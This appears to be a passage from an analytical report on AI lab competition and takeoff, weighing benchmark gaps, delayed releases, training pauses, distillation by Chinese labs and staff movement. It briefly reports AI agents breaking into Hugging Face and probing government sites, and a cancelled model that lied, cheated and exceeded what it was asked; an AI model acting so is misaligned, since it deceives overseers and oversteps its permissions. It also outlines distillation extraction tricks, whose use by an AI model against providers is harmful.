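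For OpenAI and Anthropic, the correction is probably smaller. If the errors specific to each model are about 1.5 points, the gap between their best models in June was very likely under 4.5 points, or about four months of progress. A strong runaway by one lab would soon produce a much larger gap. In the earlier example, where spillovers partly offset a runaway, labs that began level were 10 points apart after a month. The tests could fail to show a lead like that for a few weeks, but they are unlikely to do so for about three months if the leader keeps releasing its best models and its advantage extends to the abilities they measure.

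Those two conditions justify some extra doubt. The earlier calculation used a 10% chance of clustering under a single-lab runaway. Given the weaknesses of the tests, 20% seems more reasonable. That change would raise the probability of a runaway, after seeing the labs close together, from 4% to 8%.

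## What do release dates hide, and what do they create?

Outsiders can test a model only once its lab gives them access, and each lab chooses when to do so. A leaderboard therefore compares one lab's latest release with another's, and one of the two is nearly always older. That difference in age can make the labs trade first place even when neither overtakes the other in its internal research.

### Two labs taking turns

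Suppose two labs improve along the same curve, gaining 15 points a year on Epoch's index. Each releases its best model every four months, one in months 0, 4 and 8 and the other in months 2, 6 and 10. Every new model is two months newer than the rival's, so it takes first place by 2.5 points and loses it two months later. The lead changes six times a year, even though the labs are equally capable throughout.

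Now suppose the second lab is really a month behind. The model it releases in month 2 is as good as the one the leader had in month 1. The leader's newest public model dates from month 0, so the follower still takes first place. The same thing happens at each of its releases:

| Month | Who releases | Margin at 15 points a year | Margin at 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Follower | 1.25 | 12.5 |
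| 4 | Leader | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| 6 | Follower | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | Leader | 3.75 | 37.5 |

To get the general rule, let L be the follower's time lag in months and d the number of months since the leader's last release. The follower's new model matches what the leader had L months ago, while the leader's public model is what it had d months ago. The leader never gets worse, so the more recent of these is the better model:

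follower takes first place if L < d

The leader then retakes first place with its own next release. The condition doesn't depend on the speed of progress. As the table shows, the lead changes on the same dates when progress is ten times as fast, so leapfrogging is possible in a rapid takeoff, contrary to what Sacks wrote. Leapfrogging can also be absent when there is no rapid takeoff. In Bostrom's example the rival is six months behind, so if the leader released a model every four months, the rival would never hold first place before or during the takeoff.

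The margins are more informative. When a lab loses first place and then regains it, the margins of the two lead changes add up to what that lab gained between its own releases. When Google briefly led in late 2025, those margins were 3 points and 1.3 points, so OpenAI's best score had risen 4.3 points between August and December. That is about 13 points a year, the ordinary pace. At 150 points a year, the two margins would have added up to about 50 points. Measurement error of a point or two per model is too small to explain that difference.

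Alternation limits how far behind the follower can be, which is some evidence against a single-lab runaway. In the earlier example of a runaway partly offset by spillovers, the lag settled at 3.6 months. If that leader released a model every four months, the follower could hold first place only for about the last 12 days before each new release. Regular turns of several weeks in first place would be hard to explain under those conditions.

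The limit gets tighter when labs release more often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. On that schedule, a rival would have had to be within a month or two of OpenAI to pass it. OpenAI then cancelled the October model and didn't upgrade the Astra line until GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so rivals had longer to pass it without having done anything better.

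### Models that outsiders can't test

So far each lab has released its best model as soon as it had one. Real labs wait, and some wait longer than others. If the leader keeps its models back for longer than the follower does, the condition becomes:

follower takes first place if L < d + (leader's wait − follower's wait)

Suppose the follower is four months behind the leader but releases each model one month after finishing it, while the leader waits four months and made its last release two months ago. The leader's newest public model was therefore finished six months ago. A model the follower releases today matches what the leader had five months ago, so the follower takes first place among public models despite being behind.

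Four months would be a long wait before release, but labs have waited nearly that long. The table gives the earliest date in 2026 on which each model is known to have existed, and the lab may have finished training it well before then.

| Model | Known inside the lab | Available to selected outsiders | Available to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | By 7 April | Never, but a successor on 9 June |
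| OpenAI's unit-distance model | Early May | Not by 20 July | Not by 20 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | Within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never | Never |

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. The website mythos.one, relying on press reports, says that leaked drafts of a blog post made the name public in March. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, but only selected partners could use the model, and Willison quoted the company as saying it did not plan to make it generally available. Two months later Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Everyone got access to Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

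The public therefore waited 15 weeks for a model of the class that Anthropic's staff already had. OpenAI was first on Epoch's index throughout the spring, but outsiders could not tell whether it would have stayed first if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in February. It might have, because OpenAI had unreleased models too. In April Willison mentioned that stronger ones were "on the near horizon".

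In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that staff had given it the problem about two weeks before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that on 20 July the model was still in limited internal use, which the company had suspended for a time because of unwanted behaviour. So at least ten weeks passed between the model's first known success and any release.

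GPT-6 Astra took less time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported extra safety testing and OpenAI's statement on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Less than four weeks after that statement, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

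Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the model would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Any chart of OpenAI's progress that uses only released models leaves it out.

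### How much a wait can hide

A wait before release hides progress equal to the lab's speed multiplied by the length of the wait. At 15 points a year, Anthropic's 15-week wait hides about 4 points. That is far more than the 0.3 points that separated the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in June, so public scores couldn't have shown which company was really ahead. But it is much less than the gap between GPT-5 and its predecessors from about a year earlier.

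In a runaway, the same release delay would hide much more. Suppose two labs are level when one speeds up to 150 points a year while the other continues at 15, and both release models 15 weeks after finishing them. When their public scores start to diverge, the real gap is already about 39 points if the follower learns nothing from the leader. With spillovers as strong as in the earlier example, the gap is about 26 points, but that is probably too low because it is harder to learn from a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

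Unreleased models seem to be well ahead of released ones at present. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, who said that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. A mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude that the public can't use to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs.

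This is good evidence that the public frontier lags behind the internal frontier (the best models labs have trained, released or not). It's much weaker evidence that either company is ahead of the other. The proofs concern different problems, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the two models, and "far more powerful" could mean 5 or 30 points higher on Epoch's index.

### When a lab stops training

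When a lab releases a model late, the delay hides progress the lab has already made. On a leaderboard, this looks the same as a pause in training, which prevents progress, because in both cases the next model arrives later than it would have.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI paused again in September after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI dates the second pause from 20 September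 to 1 October.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped, OpenAI would have lost only about one point at the recent rate, though it may have lost more by holding the largest runs for longer. At 150 points a year, a 25-day stop would mean losing ten points. A leader in a fast takeoff could therefore lose most of a short lead by pausing for safety reasons while its rival carried on, and the labs would then look close because of the pause.

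The rival, Anthropic, did carry on in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs in September. If every lab stopped for the same length of time, the gaps between them would not change. Anthropic has also slowed down at least once. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

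### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

The most obvious reason to release a model early is money. A lab can't sell customers access to a model before releasing it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* points out that Anthropic promised every customer a Mythos-class model within weeks, a day after sharing its plans to go public. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company seeking investors has good reason to show that it can sell its best work.

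Labs can also time releases around their rivals', holding a finished model until a competitor takes first place and then responding within days. This produces more lead changes than fixed schedules would. It also makes the public margins less reliable, because a leader could release a model just good enough to regain first place and keep a much better one for itself. Its public margin would then stay small however large its real lead was. Nobody has shown that a lab does this deliberately, but a company that holds back its strongest models for safety reasons produces the same pattern.

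Labs have cited safety as the reason for most of the long waits, and it affects the leader most. The first lab to build a model with dangerous abilities has to work out how to contain it, while followers with weaker models can release them as usual. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. If new dangers tend to appear with the largest advances, labs will wait longest to release the models that are furthest ahead, and public scores will make the gap between labs look smaller than it is.

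For takeoff, the most important reason to delay a release is that a lab can use the model itself. While the public had no access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using it heavily for coding and generating data. Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise do this kind of work. Siddiqui reports that by September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If AI systems became good enough at research to speed up progress several times over, a lab short of chips would have a strong incentive to keep them for its own research.

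A single-lab runaway would make that lab more likely to keep its best models secret, which would hide the runaway. Similar capabilities among public models are therefore weaker evidence against a runaway than they would be if labs chose their release dates at random. The incentive for secrecy is limited, though, because labs still need revenue or investors to pay for more chips, and most investors want to see what they are funding.

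### Could a large lead stay secret?

News that a model exists gets out quickly. The Mythos name leaked within about five weeks of Anthropic's staff first using the model. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the same day OpenAI confirmed it. Siddiqui mentions public warnings by former researchers. People who leave a lab also know roughly how good its best model was, even if they can't take the model with them, and their new employers can learn a good deal from what they think is worth trying.

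Information about how good a model is leaks less readily. Mills's sources gave no scores, and the early leaks about Mythos described it only as a tier above Anthropic's existing models. But Mills's sources do offer some evidence about the gap between the two companies. They said staff at both found their internal models hard to control and doubted they could release them safely. If one company had been 30 points ahead of the other, at least a few of those two dozen people would probably have known, and that lead would have been the bigger story.

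Revenue is a poor indicator of a hidden lead because an unreleased model earns nothing directly. A lab might use the model to build better or cheaper products, which would raise sales after some months, but an ordinary improvement could do the same. It would be more suspicious if a company kept spending heavily on chips while offering customers less computing power, though training an ordinary new model also takes many chips.

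Heavy use of a model outside the lab leaves traces. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find such flaws. But the jump came two months after the model was announced, so watching for it would have been a slow way to discover a secret model, and a lab that shared its model with nobody would not have caused it.

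Outside evaluators are better placed to notice a lead. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations were starting assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of this involves comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but METR has also had access to internal data at Anthropic, including evidence about research speed. Its staff may therefore come to know more about the gap than anyone at either lab, though they may not be able to publish what they learn.

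A lab could probably hide the size of its lead for three or four months, but it would struggle to hide for much longer that something unusual was happening. That justifies changing the earlier estimate again, by raising the chance that a single-lab runaway would leave public scores close together from 20% to 30%. The probability of a runaway then rises from 8% to 12%.

Time reduces this doubt as long as labs eventually release their models. If one company had secretly pulled far ahead in the autumn of 2026, its releases in the spring of 2027 should make the gap obvious. But Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If they did stop, public scores could stay close for years while the gap between their internal models grew.

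## How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

A lab can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale. If distillation explains much of how those labs stay within months of the frontier, their closeness to it is weak evidence of how fast they could improve alone. If the leading labs stopped releasing their best models, their rivals would have less to learn from.

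### What a student model learns

In distillation, a lab sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, saves the responses and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that labs collect the intermediate steps of the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. The answer to a mathematics problem is little help with the next problem, but a worked solution shows the student how to break a problem down and when to abandon a dead end. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students that learned from the teacher's exact reasoning outperformed students that learned from summaries of it.

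Copying an ability costs much less than discovering it. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem once in 1,000 tries. With reinforcement learning, it needs 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce one success it can learn from. A teacher model that solves the problem half the time needs only two, on average, to supply a worked solution. The lab copying the ability also avoids paying for the experiments that failed while the teacher's developers worked out how to train it. It still has to spend money on collecting outputs and on computing power for training, because the student model's ability depends partly on how much it has of each, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out.

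DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that copy solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, solved 73%. R1 itself, a far larger model, solved 80%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is normal practice across the industry.

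The student in that experiment came close to its teacher's performance but did not exceed it, as expected from pure imitation. Training rewards the student for giving the teacher's response even when it is wrong, so a perfect copy would only equal the teacher. In practice, copies fall short, and by the time one is ready, the teacher's developer has usually built a better model.

### When a student can pass its teacher

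A lab can avoid this ceiling by selecting what the student copies. If a teacher solves a typical problem on 60% of its tries, five tries will nearly always include at least one success. The lab can run all five programs and keep one that works. A student trained only on the successes may succeed more often than the teacher does on a single try.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a student trained this way could learn to solve problems that the teacher can't.

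Further reinforcement learning can also make a student model better than its teacher. Cognition, an American company that makes coding tools, made SWE-2 by further training Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. The scores are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Coding test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
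| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Opus. If Anthropic is right, a model trained partly on Opus's outputs now beats Fable 5.1, a stronger Claude model than Opus, on two of the four tests. The extra training added about the same number of points on every test. That was enough to pass Fable 5.1 on the tests where K3 was already close, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it closed only 6 points of a 34-point gap.

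An earlier Cognition model gained even more. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that reinforcement learning raised Kimi K2.7 from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, above Claude Opus 4.7's 38.5%. They argue that these gains challenge the idea of a ceiling on what such training can add. Both sets of results cover only coding and come from a company advertising its own models, but they make it unsafe to assume that a lab that started by copying another will always stay behind it.

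### What the American labs allege

David Sacks was one of the first officials to accuse a Chinese lab of distillation. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Sacks told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model using knowledge distilled from OpenAI's. His post about leapfrogging seven months later counted American companies, so it did not contradict his accusation, but when he wrote it he already believed that a rival could catch up by copying.

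OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to evade its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each one a prompt and Claude's response. Anthropic attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

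Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
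| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic alleges that some of the exchanges had purposes other than training a model to imitate Claude. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of them for training. It says most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for AI research, including building practice environments for reinforcement learning and studying model designs. Using Claude for research is more like hiring an engineer than copying answers, and the limits of imitation don't apply to it.

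OpenAI described a much smaller campaign in July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days and stopped the operation on 28 July. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

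### What outsiders can check

The method is well supported. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which OpenAI has since fixed. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't confirm this without the records. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot.

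The counts depend on these attributions. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure, for an overlapping period, was five times as large. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later traced more traffic to Alibaba.

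Three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named six companies and said the earliest campaign, by DeepSeek, had begun by late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory strengthens the claim that distillation happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the accusing companies told them.

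China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Its response defends distillation in general but doesn't address fake accounts or secretly forwarded requests. The accused labs have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop in July.

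Several Chinese labs therefore probably trained on large quantities of Claude's outputs. The quantities are Anthropic's estimates, and Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret them. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that people who didn't know about the distillation would see Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that the restrictions don't work.

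### How much do the followers depend on it?

Anthropic says Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That phrase could mean a fifth of their progress or four-fifths. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the U.S. agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI.

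Similarities between models don't reliably show how much of the catching up comes from distillation. A model may sound like Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's answers, or because the web is full of text that people produced with Claude. Shared rare mistakes would be better evidence of copying than a shared style, but they wouldn't show how much the copying contributed. A model could keep the odd habits of the model it copied and still owe most of its ability to its own later training.

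Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 generations of its Qwen models. But Qwen3.7-Max came out in May 2026, so most of the 151 million exchanges came too late to improve it. If distillation was important to that model, Alibaba must have done it with the smaller amount of data it had collected by then.

The labs' behaviour suggests that they value outputs from the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. This is some evidence that followers can copy only what the leader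 makes widely available.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could be a useful comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. So at least one well-informed person thought distillation would make a real difference. ByteDance also isn't among the labs Anthropic has accused of distillation. But it has far more money than Moonshot or Zhipu, so a simple comparison of their models would mix up the effects of distillation and spending.

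Kimi K3's results suggest that distillation may make some followers look closer to the leaders than they are. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a White House memo of April 2026 that distillation could yield products that appear to match American ones "on select benchmarks". K3 was within 7 points of Fable 5.1 on three of Cognition's tests, ahead of it on one of those, and 34 points behind on the fourth. Anthropic says its own research found that training a model on another model's reasoning improves it even on subjects that the copied exchanges barely cover. Kratsios's warning and Anthropic's finding could both be true if the trained model improves on everything but least on the hardest tasks. K3's scores would show much the same pattern without any distillation, though, because any two models can score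 similarly on easier tests even when one is more capable.

### What the crackdown could reveal

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and newer accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick Claude into revealing more. OpenAI made similar changes. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The US government has moved more slowly, and by mid-October it had not put any of the accused developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

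Cutting the data by 90% may reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. A tenth of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three labs in February. Anthropic says that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Distillers can also switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did, or buy old conversations from resellers. Losing access to the exact reasoning may hurt them more than losing volume, since OpenAI found that models learn less from summaries of reasoning than from the reasoning itself.

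Suppose a Chinese lab seven months behind has been improving by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, as fast as the frontier, and then loses all access to American outputs. If distillation supplied 80% of its progress, the lab would slow to 3 points a year and its gap would grow from about 9 points to 15 in six months. If distillation supplied 20%, the gap would reach only about 10 points. The difference would be visible despite errors of a point or two in each score. If the defences hold, the models that Chinese labs release in the first half of 2027 should therefore provide better evidence of distillation's contribution than any count of exchanges.

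In the 80% case, we could learn almost nothing about the lab's own research from how close it is to the leader today. Its scores would keep rising with the leader's as long as the leader released its models, even if the leader's AI had begun to speed up research. Once the leader stopped releasing them, it could pull away quickly. In the 20% case, the lab would nearly keep pace on its own, so its position would be evidence that no American lab was progressing much faster.

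This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Balaji Srinivasan's forecast of a balance of power than for Sacks's argument. If some labs keep up only by copying others, they could fall behind when the leader withdraws its models. They might still keep up if they can use what they copied to do their own research, as Alibaba allegedly did with Claude's help.

### The labs at the top

Distillation is a much weaker explanation for the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. The American allegations concern Chinese companies. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) mentions speculation that some labs train commercial models partly on direct competitors' outputs, but it doesn't claim to show that any lab does.

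The release dates also count against copying as the main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic released nearly equal models on the same day in February 2026, so neither could have trained on the other's new model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which matched GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 Pro, so it had reached that level without learning from Fable 5. Each company could still have learned from the other's older models, but imitating those models would not explain how both kept surpassing them.

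If one of the two companies did nearly all the original research and the other mostly copied, the copier would have to wait for each release, collect outputs, train on them and test the result, so it would usually be months behind. A rival that repeatedly matches or passes the best public model must be adding a good deal of its own work.

The closeness of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore better evidence against a single-lab runaway than that of any Chinese lab. For these two companies, distillation gives little reason to raise the earlier estimate of a 30% chance that public scores would stay close during a runaway. The chance would be much higher for a Chinese lab that depended heavily on their outputs, so its closeness should be treated as weaker evidence.

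## How do shared staff, data suppliers and ideas keep labs level?

Advances can spread between OpenAI and Anthropic because they recruit from the same pool of researchers, buy training tasks from the same kinds of firms, and can each imitate whatever the other proves will work. They don't seem to stay level by training on each other's outputs. They also buy similar chips with fast-growing budgets, which could keep them level even if nothing passed between them. Some of these mechanisms might stop working if progress became ten times as fast as it is today.

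### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who move to a rival can't legally take code or documents, but they remember which experiments failed, which can save the new employer months of work. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so researchers can join a rival as soon as they leave, although trade-secret law still applies.

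Zeki Data, a data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It found that three in five of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months joined one of three direct rivals: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In June 2026, two very senior people left within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

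Some of the people who move between labs work on AI self-improvement. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) mentions a report that Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was rejoining OpenAI to work on self-improvement.

This movement doesn't necessarily keep labs level, because it mostly goes one way. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. In an earlier study covered by Fortune (2025), the investment firm SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's ratio partly reflects its rapid growth, since any company that more than doubles its research staff each year will hire many people for each one who leaves. Even so, Anthropic learns more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals learn from Anthropic's. If the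 leading lab attracts the most people and loses the fewest, staff mobility will help it extend its lead.

### What Meta bought

Meta ran something close to an experiment on how much ability a lab can acquire with money and new staff. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. It then went on what *Life After Llama* calls a hiring spree, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

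The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta had rebuilt its training methods in nine months and could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Some of that gain must have come from published research, so the new staff brought less with them than the full gain suggests. Meta also admitted gaps in coding and in long tasks done by agents, both very important for automating AI research. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that a July update still trailed the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on one coding leaderboard.

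Then, in October, Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, between Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). The overhaul had begun 14 months earlier, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Meta recovered less in coding, where it had no model in Arena's top 15 in November.

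So a company with enough money can get from well behind to near the frontier in a little over a year. It's hard to tell how much of this progress came from the researchers, because Meta also gave them a new gigawatt-scale data centre to train on. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, treats the models as a test of both investments together.

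Fourteen months is quick for rebuilding a lab but slow compared with many forecasts of takeoff. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives less than a year after superhuman programming. A company that began a recovery like Meta's when the leader achieved superhuman programming would still be rebuilding when the leader reached superintelligence.

### The same data from the same firms

Every leading lab trains its models on much the same public web text, which gives the models similar general knowledge. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which requires environments, or simulated workplaces where a model can practise, and tasks that can be graded automatically. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

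Many labs buy training tasks and environments from outside firms. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, found that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 and that suppliers can sell the same task to several labs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one supplier, Trajectory Labs, that builds environments for several frontier companies. If three labs train on the same tasks, their models will improve at the same things, even if the labs learn nothing about each other.

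A lab can also pay for exclusive use of an environment, which two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain costs four to five times as much. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At that rate, exclusive use of $1 billion worth of shared environments would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, so a leading lab could afford to keep its most valuable tasks from its rivals.

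Labs already take precautions when they think a supplier might reveal confidential information. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, other labs cut back their work with Scale so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most, according to SemiAnalysis. Labs are also building more training environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential and partly because they have the expertise in fields such as AI research. So the tasks most useful for teaching AI to do AI research are probably the ones labs share least.

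Whether shared suppliers matter in a takeoff depends on whether AI still needs human experts to make its training data. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model came up earlier, told Transformer that he expects AI to learn mostly from data and environments that AI can generate. The leader would then stop needing the suppliers it shares with its rivals. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads, and that collecting it would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Rivals would then have time to hire the same experts. Shared suppliers therefore help keep labs level mainly if the takeoff is slow for other reasons.

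### How reasoning models spread

Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. When a lab announces that something works, rivals learn what to try, even if the lab keeps the method secret. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising research directions, only one of which will succeed, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, the lab would need five and a half months on average to find the right one, but only one month if a rival had already revealed which it was. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible.

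OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented case. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company revealed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". The other labs released their first reasoning models on these dates:

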